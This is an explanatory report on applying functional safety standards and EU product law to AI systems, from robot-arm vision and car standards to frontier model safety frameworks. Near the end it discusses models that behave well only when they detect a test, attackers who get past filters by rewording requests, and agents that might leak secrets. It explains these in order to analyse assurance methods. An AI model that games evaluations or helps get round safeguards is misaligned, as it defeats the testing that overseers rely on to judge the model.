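This procedure prevents a team from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, and it helps an assessor find a property that nobody tested. But it does not produce the numbers, and nobody can calculate how much safer the arm becomes when the team collects 1,000 images of a scenario instead of 500. The number of staged entries has a clearer statistical basis, but it only supports a limit of one miss in 10,000, which is 1,000 times what SIL 2 allows.

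The Bureau of Indian Standards suggests that rare events with serious consequences should appear in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This gives testers more chances to find a dangerous weakness, but they must correct for the extra cases before estimating how often the network will fail in everyday use.

Certification companies have begun to sell this kind of evidence. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose platform tests AI systems without access to their parameters or training data and gives confidence limits for the results. TÜV SÜD acknowledged that there are few established procedures for turning AI test results into evidence for an assessment. Testing this way can measure how often a network fails on a set of images, but somebody still has to show that the images represent the factory.

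### Supervisors, backups and second networks

Tests of the network cannot reach the target, so the design around it has to provide the rest. TR 5469 favors an architecture that keeps the system safe when the AI fails, rather than efforts that only improve the AI. It describes three architectures, which engineers can combine.

In the first, a supervision function keeps the AI's commands within safe limits. Suppose a network controls the robot arm's speed as the arm moves towards a wall. A simple fixed limit would either be too high near the wall or slow the arm down everywhere. Engineers can instead calculate how fast the arm may move at each distance and still stop in time. If *d* is the remaining distance and *a* is the braking deceleration, the speed *v* is safe as long as:

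v² ≤ 2ad

If the brakes slow the arm at 4 metres per second squared, the arm may move at up to 2 metres per second when it is half a metre from the wall, and up to 1 metre per second at 12.5 centimetres. If the network commands a higher speed, ordinary software brakes the arm. Assuming the brakes act without delay, the arm cannot reach the wall at speed, whatever the network does. Control engineers call this kind of rule a barrier function. The rule uses only the arm's position and speed, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods.

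These limits have to leave the network some freedom. If they only ever allow one command, the network adds nothing to the limiter.

The second architecture is a simple backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem. The backup might be a conventional controller, or it might switch off the power, which works well for the robot arm but would be a poor choice for an aircraft. A monitor can check for inputs that differ from the training data, outputs outside a known range, or signs of uncertainty inside the network. Engineers must also check that the backup has enough time to act, since a heavy machine does not stop at once.

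The monitor must detect the danger itself. When the network wrongly reports that nobody is near the arm, that output is within the normal range, so a range check won't catch the error. The network may also give a wrong answer with high confidence. If it misses one worker in 1,000 and the target is one in 10 million, the monitor has to catch 9,999 of every 10,000 misses, and testers would need enough misses to confirm that it does.

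A sensitive monitor also causes false alarms. If the camera takes 10 images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it stops the arm 3.6 times an hour. Operators may then ask engineers to make the monitor less sensitive. The light curtain avoids both problems because it detects the worker's body directly, without relying on the network.

In the third architecture, several models work on the same task, and the system combines their answers. The factory could add a thermal camera with its own network and stop the arm if either network sees a person. If each network misses one worker in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same worker once in a million entries. But if the second network misses 5% of the workers the first misses, both miss the same worker about once in 20,000 entries.

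TR 5469 therefore recommends making the models as different as possible, with separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It raises the question of how to measure diversity but does not settle it. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams are not enough, and two networks trained on the same images may share more weaknesses than two programs do. The company could argue from tests and simulations that the networks have no common weaknesses, but showing fewer than one joint miss in 10 million would again take about 46 million entries.

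A person can also supervise the AI, but this may reduce safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down because it has detected black ice. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand why the car slowed down, and takes over.

### Building the argument with AMLAS

A company that cannot rely on the architecture alone has to argue that the network itself is good enough. AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for doing this. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for the robot's camera:

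| Stage | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Take the safety requirement for the component from the hazard analysis | The camera must detect anyone in the marked area in time |
| 2. Requirements | Turn it into performance and robustness requirements for the model | Detect people in every posture and at every permitted brightness |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Include enough wheelchair users, with correct labels |
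| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it and justify the design choices | Explain why the team chose this type of network |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that the developers have not used | A separate team tests it on images from other days |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model into the system, test the whole and plan for errors | Check the stopping time with the real camera and brakes |

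At each stage of AMLAS, the team fills in a template that connects its evidence to a claim. The completed templates form the part of the safety case that deals with the learned component. Because a network has no written specification, AMLAS, like TR 5469, uses requirements for data and performance instead, but it starts from the hazard and provides a ready structure for the argument.

Under AMLAS, the company sets the pass marks. AMLAS also relies on keeping the verification images in stage 5 from the developers, because developers who repeatedly adjust a model after seeing its results on those images gradually turn them into training data.

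Markus Borg and colleagues tried the method on a pedestrian emergency braking system and published the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023). The system, SMIRK, runs in a simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network uses a camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. One requirement was to recognise at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. A monitor rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

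A network that misses 7% of pedestrians in single images may still be reliable enough for a safety function, because the camera takes many images as the car approaches. If misses in successive images were independent, the network would miss a pedestrian in five consecutive images about twice in a million approaches. They are not independent, as with the robot's camera, so the team also has to test sequences of images. The project shows that engineers can complete an AMLAS argument for a small system in very limited conditions, but not how safe such a system would be on a real road.

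### What the third edition of IEC 61508 changes

The third edition of IEC 61508, due in early 2027, will adopt the three classes and call them "software technology classes". Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC.

The edition adds few rules about AI. In the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC only referred to guidance on AI published elsewhere. The final list of changes to Part 1 describes much the same approach. The headings of a new annex on "data driven systems" concern software that engineers adapt by setting parameters, rather than machine learning.

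The 2025 draft of Part 1 determined what the standard would cover:

| Class | Position in the draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|
| I | IEC 61508 applies |
| II | IEC 61508 applies together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | IEC 61508 is not stated to apply to the software; SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it |

The provision on hardware could mislead buyers, because a manufacturer could sell a SIL 2 certified computer chip with a class III network running on it, even though the certificate would cover only the chip.

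The drafts were also inconsistent. IEC's draft of Part 3 listed all three classes as software to which the standard applies, without Part 1's condition for class II. A company could have used Part 3 to argue that its class III network was within the standard's scope, even though nobody knew of adequate methods for it.

Class II depends on TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements and, according to the German standards body DIN, is for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. The comment period for the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. TÜV SÜD still described the series as under development in October. The new IEC 61508 may therefore appear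 before the specification on which its class II depends.

IEC acknowledges in the draft of Part 3 that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. But it still lets a company claim that a safety function has achieved its target failure rate if the company has met all the standard's requirements. For conventional software, engineers can at least point to decades of experience with the prescribed methods. If this rule extends to class II, a company could claim a SIL 2 failure rate for a neural network because it had followed TS 22440, whose methods have no comparable record.

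### Rules for AI in cars

The car industry already has its own document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and also covers systems that perform inadequately without malfunctioning, the subject of ISO 21448. Developers derive requirements for the AI from the requirements for the vehicle, specify and check the data, analyse possible errors, test the system and monitor it in use. They then present an assurance argument.

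Chinese standards officials want more specific rules. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a September report by the broadcaster CRI, says that China's standards authority has approved an international project on AI safety in cars. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, and participants come from countries including Germany, France and Japan. The report describes existing international standards as general principles without detailed rules for automated driving.

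Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the project should set numerical indicators. He cited a limit for automated driving of one failure in 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

If the limit refers to dangerous failures, it allows ten times as many as SIL 1, whose upper limit is one per 100,000 hours. If it also includes failures in which the car stops safely, the two figures are not comparable. Either way, developers could test it with 99% confidence by driving 46,000 hours without a failure, which would take 100 cars 46 days at 10 hours a day.

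Dividing the limit among subsystems makes testing harder, and requiring it to hold in each driving scenario makes testing harder still. If a car depends on three AI subsystems and a failure of any one counts, each could be allowed an equal share of one failure in 30,000 hours. Now suppose the limit of one failure in 10,000 hours must also hold for heavy rain at night, which makes up 1% of all driving. The cars would need 46,000 hours in those conditions, or 4.6 million hours of ordinary driving. Developers would probably have to rely on test tracks and simulation, and then show that artificial rain affects the cameras as real rain does.

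The project also plans requirements for the design of models, data sets and hardware, along with several levels of diagnosis and backup. A number therefore will not replace the prescribed process, but regulators could compare the number with the car's actual record.

### AI that writes or checks safety software

AI can affect a safety function without running in it. If a language model writes the vessel's shutdown code, the plant runs only ordinary software, but that software may still contain a mistake the model made. TR 5469 places this use at level B1.

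Engineers have long had the same problem with compilers, which translate source code into the instructions that a computer runs. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 divides such tools into three classes by the effect their mistakes can have:

| Tool class | Possible effect of a mistake | Conventional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the running program | Text editor | Model that corrects spelling in a manual |
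| T2 | The tool may miss a fault but cannot introduce one | Test tool | Model that reviews code |
| T3 | The tool may put a fault into the running program | Compiler | Model that writes code |

ISO 26262 grades a software tool by combining two ratings. Engineers first decide whether a tool error could introduce a fault into the car's safety-related software or prevent someone from finding one. They then judge how likely the team is to prevent or detect the error. If the grade requires it, they must qualify the tool, for example with records of its earlier use, an evaluation of how its manufacturer developed it, or tests of the tool itself.

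The third edition of IEC 61508 expands the rules on tools in a mandatory annex. The draft headings cover planning, classification for the intended use, installation, version control, operation and the evidence required. In the draft of Part 4, IEC distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which does not depend on another software tool, from indirect verification, which does. An engineer verifies code written by a model directly by reading it, or indirectly by running automated tests, whose results depend on the quality of the test tool.

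Language models fit these rules less well than compilers. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, so ten years of use are some evidence that it will translate the next program correctly. A language model may write different code when someone rewords the request, and its supplier may replace it within months. To rely on earlier experience, a team would at least have to keep the same version and settings and use the model for similar tasks.

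The safest approach is to treat code written by the model like code from an unknown programmer and apply all the normal checks for the required SIL. Engineers can read the code, trace it to the requirements and test it, none of which they can do as well with a network's weights. Read literally, TR 5469 leaves a class III model with no adequate methods at level B1. Checking the code makes that result less restrictive, because engineers can assess the code even though it may be impossible to assess the model.

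That approach becomes weaker when another AI does the checking. If a model makes 10 dangerous mistakes in a large program and an independent tool finds 90% of such mistakes, one remains on average. If the tool instead uses a similar model and misreads the specification in the same way in 4 of the 10 cases, it can find only 90% of the other 6, so 4.6 remain on average. The Bureau of Indian Standards similarly warns about comparing two AI systems that learned from the same data. TS 22440 will explicitly cover AI that verifies safety functions, whereas the scope of TR 5469 mentions only design and development.

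Tool classes also barely cover the earliest work. A language model that ranks hazards writes no code, so a team could place it in T1, the class with the fewest requirements. But in the tests by Wu and colleagues, language models often marked hazards that needed an ASIL as needing none. No later check of the code would reveal such a mistake, so an engineer has to check the ratings before the design begins.

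## When does the law treat compliance with a standard as evidence that an AI system is safe?

Companies generally follow IEC 61508 and related standards voluntarily, but regulators give these standards legal weight. In Britain, HSE treats a recognised standard as a possible source of good practice, so a company that followed one can cite it when an inspector asks why its protections are enough. A company that used other methods may be just as safe, but it has to show this itself.

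European Union product law presumes that a product that follows certain published standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover. This is a presumption of legal compliance, and whether the product is also safe depends on how good the requirements and the standards are.

### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

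1. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. Experts draft the standard in a committee.
3. The Commission checks the result against its request and the law.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the presumption takes effect.

A standard with this status is called a harmonised standard. Manufacturers may use other methods, but then they don't get the presumption and have to show that their product meets the law. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

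Article 82 of the EU's AI Act also lets authorities order a company to correct or withdraw a single AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The lawmakers evidently expected some compliant systems to be dangerous.

### The factory robot under machinery law

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires that a fault in a machine's control system not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement by following ISO 13849 or IEC 62061. The Commission has cited the European versions of these two standards but has not cited IEC 61508, so following IEC 61508 directly brings no presumption of conformity.

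A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update from the refrigeration trade association AREA (2026). Under the directive, manufacturers could assess even the most dangerous types of machine themselves if they followed harmonised standards that covered all the relevant requirements. The regulation removes this option for a short list of products, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a government, must assess these products.

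If the robot arm relies solely on the camera's neural network to detect workers, its manufacturer probably needs a notified body. If a light curtain stops the arm and the network only pauses it earlier to reduce wear, the network performs no safety function and the rule does not apply. Manufacturers may also argue that a network that finished learning before delivery is not "self-evolving". That reading would exempt most networks that engineers currently consider for safety functions.

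Machinery with AI would have come under the main requirements of the AI Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this overlap. The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission cites AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can follow those cited under the AI Act and receive a presumption of conformity under machinery law.

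EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes that no harmonised AI standards for machinery are available yet, but that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. A manufacturer that wants to sell the camera-only robot in 2027 will therefore have to persuade a notified body that the network is good enough, without a cited standard for how to build or test it.

### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

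The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more in common with machinery law than with the EU's data protection law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that its drafters modelled it on product safety rules. The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment of that product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

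The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

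The definition does not mention other protections. If the camera that pauses the robot fails, nobody is in danger as long as the light curtain works. But engineers normally begin a hazard analysis by assuming there are no protections, and under that assumption the same failure could be dangerous.

The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, has duties that resemble the steps of functional safety:

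| Functional safety | AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Article 9: identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety |
| Tolerable risk and SIL | Article 9: the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | No numerical limit and no grades |
| Safety plan | Article 17: a quality management system | Covers how the company works, not one project |
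| Independent assessment | Article 43: a conformity assessment | Many providers may assess their own systems |

Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. IEC 61508 puts measures in almost the same order. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance.

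The Act does not set the thresholds. A functional safety team turns a tolerable risk into a maximum failure rate, and other people can check the calculation. Under Article 9, one provider could accept a network that misses one person in 1,000 and another reject it, and both could record that they had judged the remaining risk. Article 9 also has no equivalent of the ALARP test.

Article 17 requires written procedures for 13 aspects of the provider's work, including design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Several of these would also appear in a safety plan. IEC 61508 requires more work when a failure would be more dangerous, whereas Article 17 adjusts the work to the size of the company, even though a small company can build a very dangerous system. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended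 a simplified version of these requirements from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, if they have no partner or linked companies. Small providers must still achieve the same level of protection.

### When may a company assess itself?

The answer depends on the kind of system, and sometimes on whether the company followed harmonised standards:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
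| Software that ranks job applicants, and most other uses in Annex III | The provider, whether or not it followed harmonised standards |
| Face recognition and other biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications"; otherwise a notified body |
| A toy with an AI safety component | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant toy requirements and standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements; otherwise a notified body |
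| A machine in which a self-evolving learned system performs a safety function | A notified body |

The first row differs most from functional safety. IEC 61508 highly recommends an independent assessor even at SIL 1, but the AI Act lets the provider of hiring software check its own compliance without one.

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council clarified that adding a high-risk AI system to a toy or similar product does not force the manufacturer to use a notified body (an outside assessor) if the product law allows self-assessment. To self-assess, the manufacturer must apply standards that also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. According to Mondaq, a product remains high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines even if its manufacturer chooses self-assessment.

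### Which AI standards exist?

Nobody can use the toy manufacturer's option yet, because the necessary standards are missing. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission made its first formal request for standards in 2023. The standards were due by August 2025, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date.

So far, the Commission has cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two bodies approved it in June 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who implement it are presumed to comply with Article 17.

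Standards for the systems themselves are taking longer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects still in development. A draft on cybersecurity went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the expected publication date. The Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard. A provider can therefore obtain a presumption today that it manages its work properly, but not that its system is accurate or its remaining risk acceptable.

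The delay is the main reason the lawmakers gave for postponing the high-risk rules:

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission had proposed linking the dates to the availability of standards. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

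Older systems have a further exemption. For example, a company that sells one unit of an AI medical scanner before 2 August 2028 may keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it could also discourage improvements. A company unsure whether retraining a network counts as a significant change has a reason to postpone it, even when data drift has made the network less reliable.

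In October 2026 the Commission also proposed cutting the average time to produce a European standard from about six years to four, as reported in Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Companies could use some intermediate results to demonstrate compliance before a standard is finished. That would help with fast-moving technology, but companies would be relying on documents that had received less scrutiny.

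### Who decides what is acceptable?

When a law requires only that risk be "acceptable", whoever writes the detailed criteria makes a political decision as well as a technical one. HSE's limit for industrial disasters at least came from a judgement by ministers, but a comparable limit for AI could come from a committee whose members the public cannot identify.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committees' minutes and the names of consultants' clients.

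The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, explain the law and comment on drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they involve small companies and groups that represent society. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning.

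These safeguards give the Commission a veto and let critics take part, but they do not show who has the most influence. The Commission had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it is poorly placed to check the complaint. It also considers standard-setting a private activity and says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness.

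The lawmakers kept some decisions for themselves. Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices outright, and a company can't make them legal by following a standard. Since 2 December 2026, the banned practices have included using AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In HSE's terms, the lawmakers have defined part of the unacceptable region and left much of the rest to providers and committees.

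### Do fundamental rights fit a risk scale?

The AI Act defines risk much as IEC 61508 does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as injuries.

Suppose hiring software screens 5,000 qualified women and 5,000 qualified men. It wrongly rejects 12% of the women and 10% of the men, so 100 more women than men lose the chance of an interview. On a scale designed for injuries, a missed interview ranks far below a burn, so a team might give the problem a low priority. Under equality law, the test is whether the difference in treatment is justified. If the company screened only a tenth as many applicants, it would wrong fewer people, but the software would be just as unfair.

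Deaths and injuries are also easier to count than cases of discrimination. A factory's managers know when a robot has hit someone, but a rejected applicant usually never learns what the software did. An estimate of how often the software discriminates may therefore be based on little evidence from actual use.

The Act also protects rights in other ways. Providers must examine their data for bias, and Article 27 requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also confirmed that authorities responsible for protecting these rights can obtain documents about a system. These measures make discrimination easier to find and challenge, but they do not define how much of it would be "acceptable" under Article 9. A standard could prescribe a good way to measure differences in a system's results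 for men and women, but legislators and courts would still have to decide which differences are lawful.

### What a management certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found suitable policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. The organisation sets its own objectives and risk criteria.

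Critics object that such a certificate covers an organisation, not a product. The robot's manufacturer could hold one even if its network misses one worker in 1,000, as long as the company follows its procedures and considers this result acceptable. The certificate would be some evidence that the company looks for problems, but a buyer could not work out a failure rate from it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so complying with it creates no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 follows the Act's requirements more closely, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* shows that the draft has an annex on how the two standards correspond. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can probably reuse much of its work for EN 18286. But EN 18286 is also a management standard, so the same objection applies to it.

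CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as one part of a broader set. This is reasonable, since a safety plan also needs tests and a hazard analysis. But until the other standards are finished, the part that the Commission has cited provides the least information about any particular system.

### What happens in court after an accident?

The presumption mainly helps a company in its dealings with regulators. It has much less force when an injured person or a customer sues.

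The leading case arose from a youth centre in Dublin built by James Elliott Construction. A mineral in the crushed stone under the floors made the stone swell, which damaged the building, and the builder sued the supplier for breach of contract. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which is why the Commission has to monitor their development. But it also held that the presumption that comes with meeting such a standard does not bind a national court deciding whether goods were fit to sell under ordinary sales law.

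A new Product Liability Directive will govern injury claims over products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

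Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, but it does not presume that a product is free of defects because the manufacturer complied. The manufacturer has a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. This defence does not normally cover a voluntary standard, because the manufacturer could have chosen a different design.

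Suppose the robot arm hits a worker in grey overalls whom the network failed to detect. The manufacturer can use its compliance with a harmonised standard as evidence that the robot was as safe as people could expect, but the court may still find the robot defective. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the risk file shows that engineers knew about the detection problem and judged it acceptable, the file may help the worker more than the manufacturer.

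## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI models?

Unlike a shutdown function, which closes a valve, or the robot's camera, which looks for people, general-purpose AI models such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have no single job. The same model may answer a technician's question about the pressure vessel, write a pupil's essay and help a criminal look for weaknesses in a company's network. The method begins by defining the equipment under control, and the developer cannot do this because it cannot list the model's uses in advance.

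Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have still borrowed much of the vocabulary of functional safety. They publish safety levels, risk assessments and documents that resemble safety cases.

### Hazards when nobody has stated the use

AI researchers often treat safety as alignment, meaning that a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that this confuses what a designer wants with what safety requires. For example, a designer wants a self-driving car to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this and still break the safety requirement that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

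Similarly, a language model that does exactly what its user asks may be helping with a fraud. Alignment still matters under Khlaaf's definition of safety, which also covers failures that occur while a system is trying to meet the designer's intent. But a developer that showed that its model was aligned would still have to do a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf also objects that general-purpose models lack an operational design domain. Without one, a model has so many applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf calls evaluating its safety "intractable". Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for use on land, at sea and in the air.

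Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors go through five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could start, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the organisation's assets. The basic list has 17 fields and 8 kinds of people, so these two categories alone give 136 combinations, or 8 once the field is fixed. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer detection program that was trained on too few images of darker skin and so may miss cancers in some patients. Khlaaf gives this hazard the second-highest class for both severity and frequency.

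Stating what a model will be used for makes the list of hazards manageable, but it does not show how often each hazard will cause harm. Khlaaf leaves how to estimate that frequency outside the method and calls it an open problem.

### Does a systematic method find more than a workshop?

Some developers' published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts as ways to identify hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that without a systematic method, it is hard to check whether the experts have missed something. Mylius applied STPA, which examines how people and machines control one another, to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation.

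The analysis identified technical, human, organisational and operational causes that the sketch had not made explicit. In one scenario, nothing is broken, but commercial pressure leads staff to postpone a safety measure, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on it. Experts in a workshop might think of this too, but STPA requires them to examine every command in turn. They also record the hazard and loss each scenario leads to, so they can find the affected parts of the analysis when the system changes.

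The study demonstrates STPA but does not compare it with other methods. The researchers who wrote the sketch did not intend it to be complete, and Mylius did not run a workshop on the same case. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. As evidence that STPA need not be expensive, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. That trial dealt with the reliability of Google's services, so it is weak evidence of what analysing an AI model would cost.

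Mylius kept the work manageable by analysing one use of the model, one of six possible losses and one of 18 hazards. The analysis took the list of hazards as given. STPA can therefore help a team work out how a known hazard might lead to harm, but with a general-purpose model it is harder to decide which hazards belong on the list. The study fits Khlaaf's advice quite well because it covers a stated use, research inside one company.

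### Safety levels and capability thresholds

Developers decide how much protection a model needs mainly by testing what it can do. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", and OpenAI uses the grades "High" and "Critical". Feakins and colleagues see these as a possible counterpart to SILs, but the two scales measure different things:

| | Safety integrity level | Capability threshold |
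|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The gap between the unprotected risk and the tolerable risk | What the model can do in tests |
| What it determines | How rarely a safety function may fail, and how strictly engineers must develop it | When the developer must add or strengthen safeguards |
| Effect of other protections | They can lower the SIL that a function needs | They do not change what the model can do |
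| Who defines the levels | An international committee | Each developer |

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment of two models it released in November 2026. Both reached "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, and Astra also reached "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet to Astra. The grades indicate how dangerous a model could be if misused, much like severity ratings in a hazard analysis. They don't specify how often the safeguards may fail, whereas SIL 2 allows at most one failure in 100 demands.

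Thresholds do have a practical advantage, because a developer can test a model's capabilities before anyone has used it to cause harm, and without knowing how many criminals will try.

But a threshold is only useful if people can tell when a model has crossed it. An engineer who calculates a PFD for the vessel knows the pass mark before starting, but the pass mark for an AI model can be less clear. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biology threshold. The same blogger, thezvi, agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

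### Why misuse and deception have no reliable failure rate

If a regulator applied HSE's limit for industrial disasters to attacks carried out with an AI model's help, it would allow an attack that killed 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, and it assumes that one serious attempt in 100 would succeed without safeguards.

| Serious attempts per year | Successful attacks per year without safeguards | Risk reduction factor needed | Corresponding SIL |
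|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 4 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Plant owners have records of how often outlet valves close by mistake, but no one has a comparable record of attacks that a new model makes possible. The one-in-100 figure is also a guess, and analysts would have to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

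The safeguards have no stable failure rate either. Suppose a filter lets through 1 harmful request in 5,000, chosen at random. An attacker who tries 5,000 different wordings has a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and can then share that wording. The shutdown function on a pressure vessel has no such attacker to stop, because the pressure does not change in response to the function's weaknesses. A more realistic measure for AI safeguards would be the share of determined attackers they stop, but testers would have to guess how skilled and patient those attackers are.

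Deception causes a different problem, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. The formula for failure-free testing gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 after 46,000 successful tests. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 4,600 tests are informative, and the limit rises to one in 1,000. Testers can make this correction only if they can tell which tests the model recognised. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, as thezvi notes.

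Multiplying severity by probability also breaks down if the worst outcome is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible probability then seems to produce an infinite risk. To address this, they suggest the ALARP principle, which requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This helps only if people agree to put a finite value on the harm, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of avoiding an infinite harm.

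### Attempts to set numerical limits

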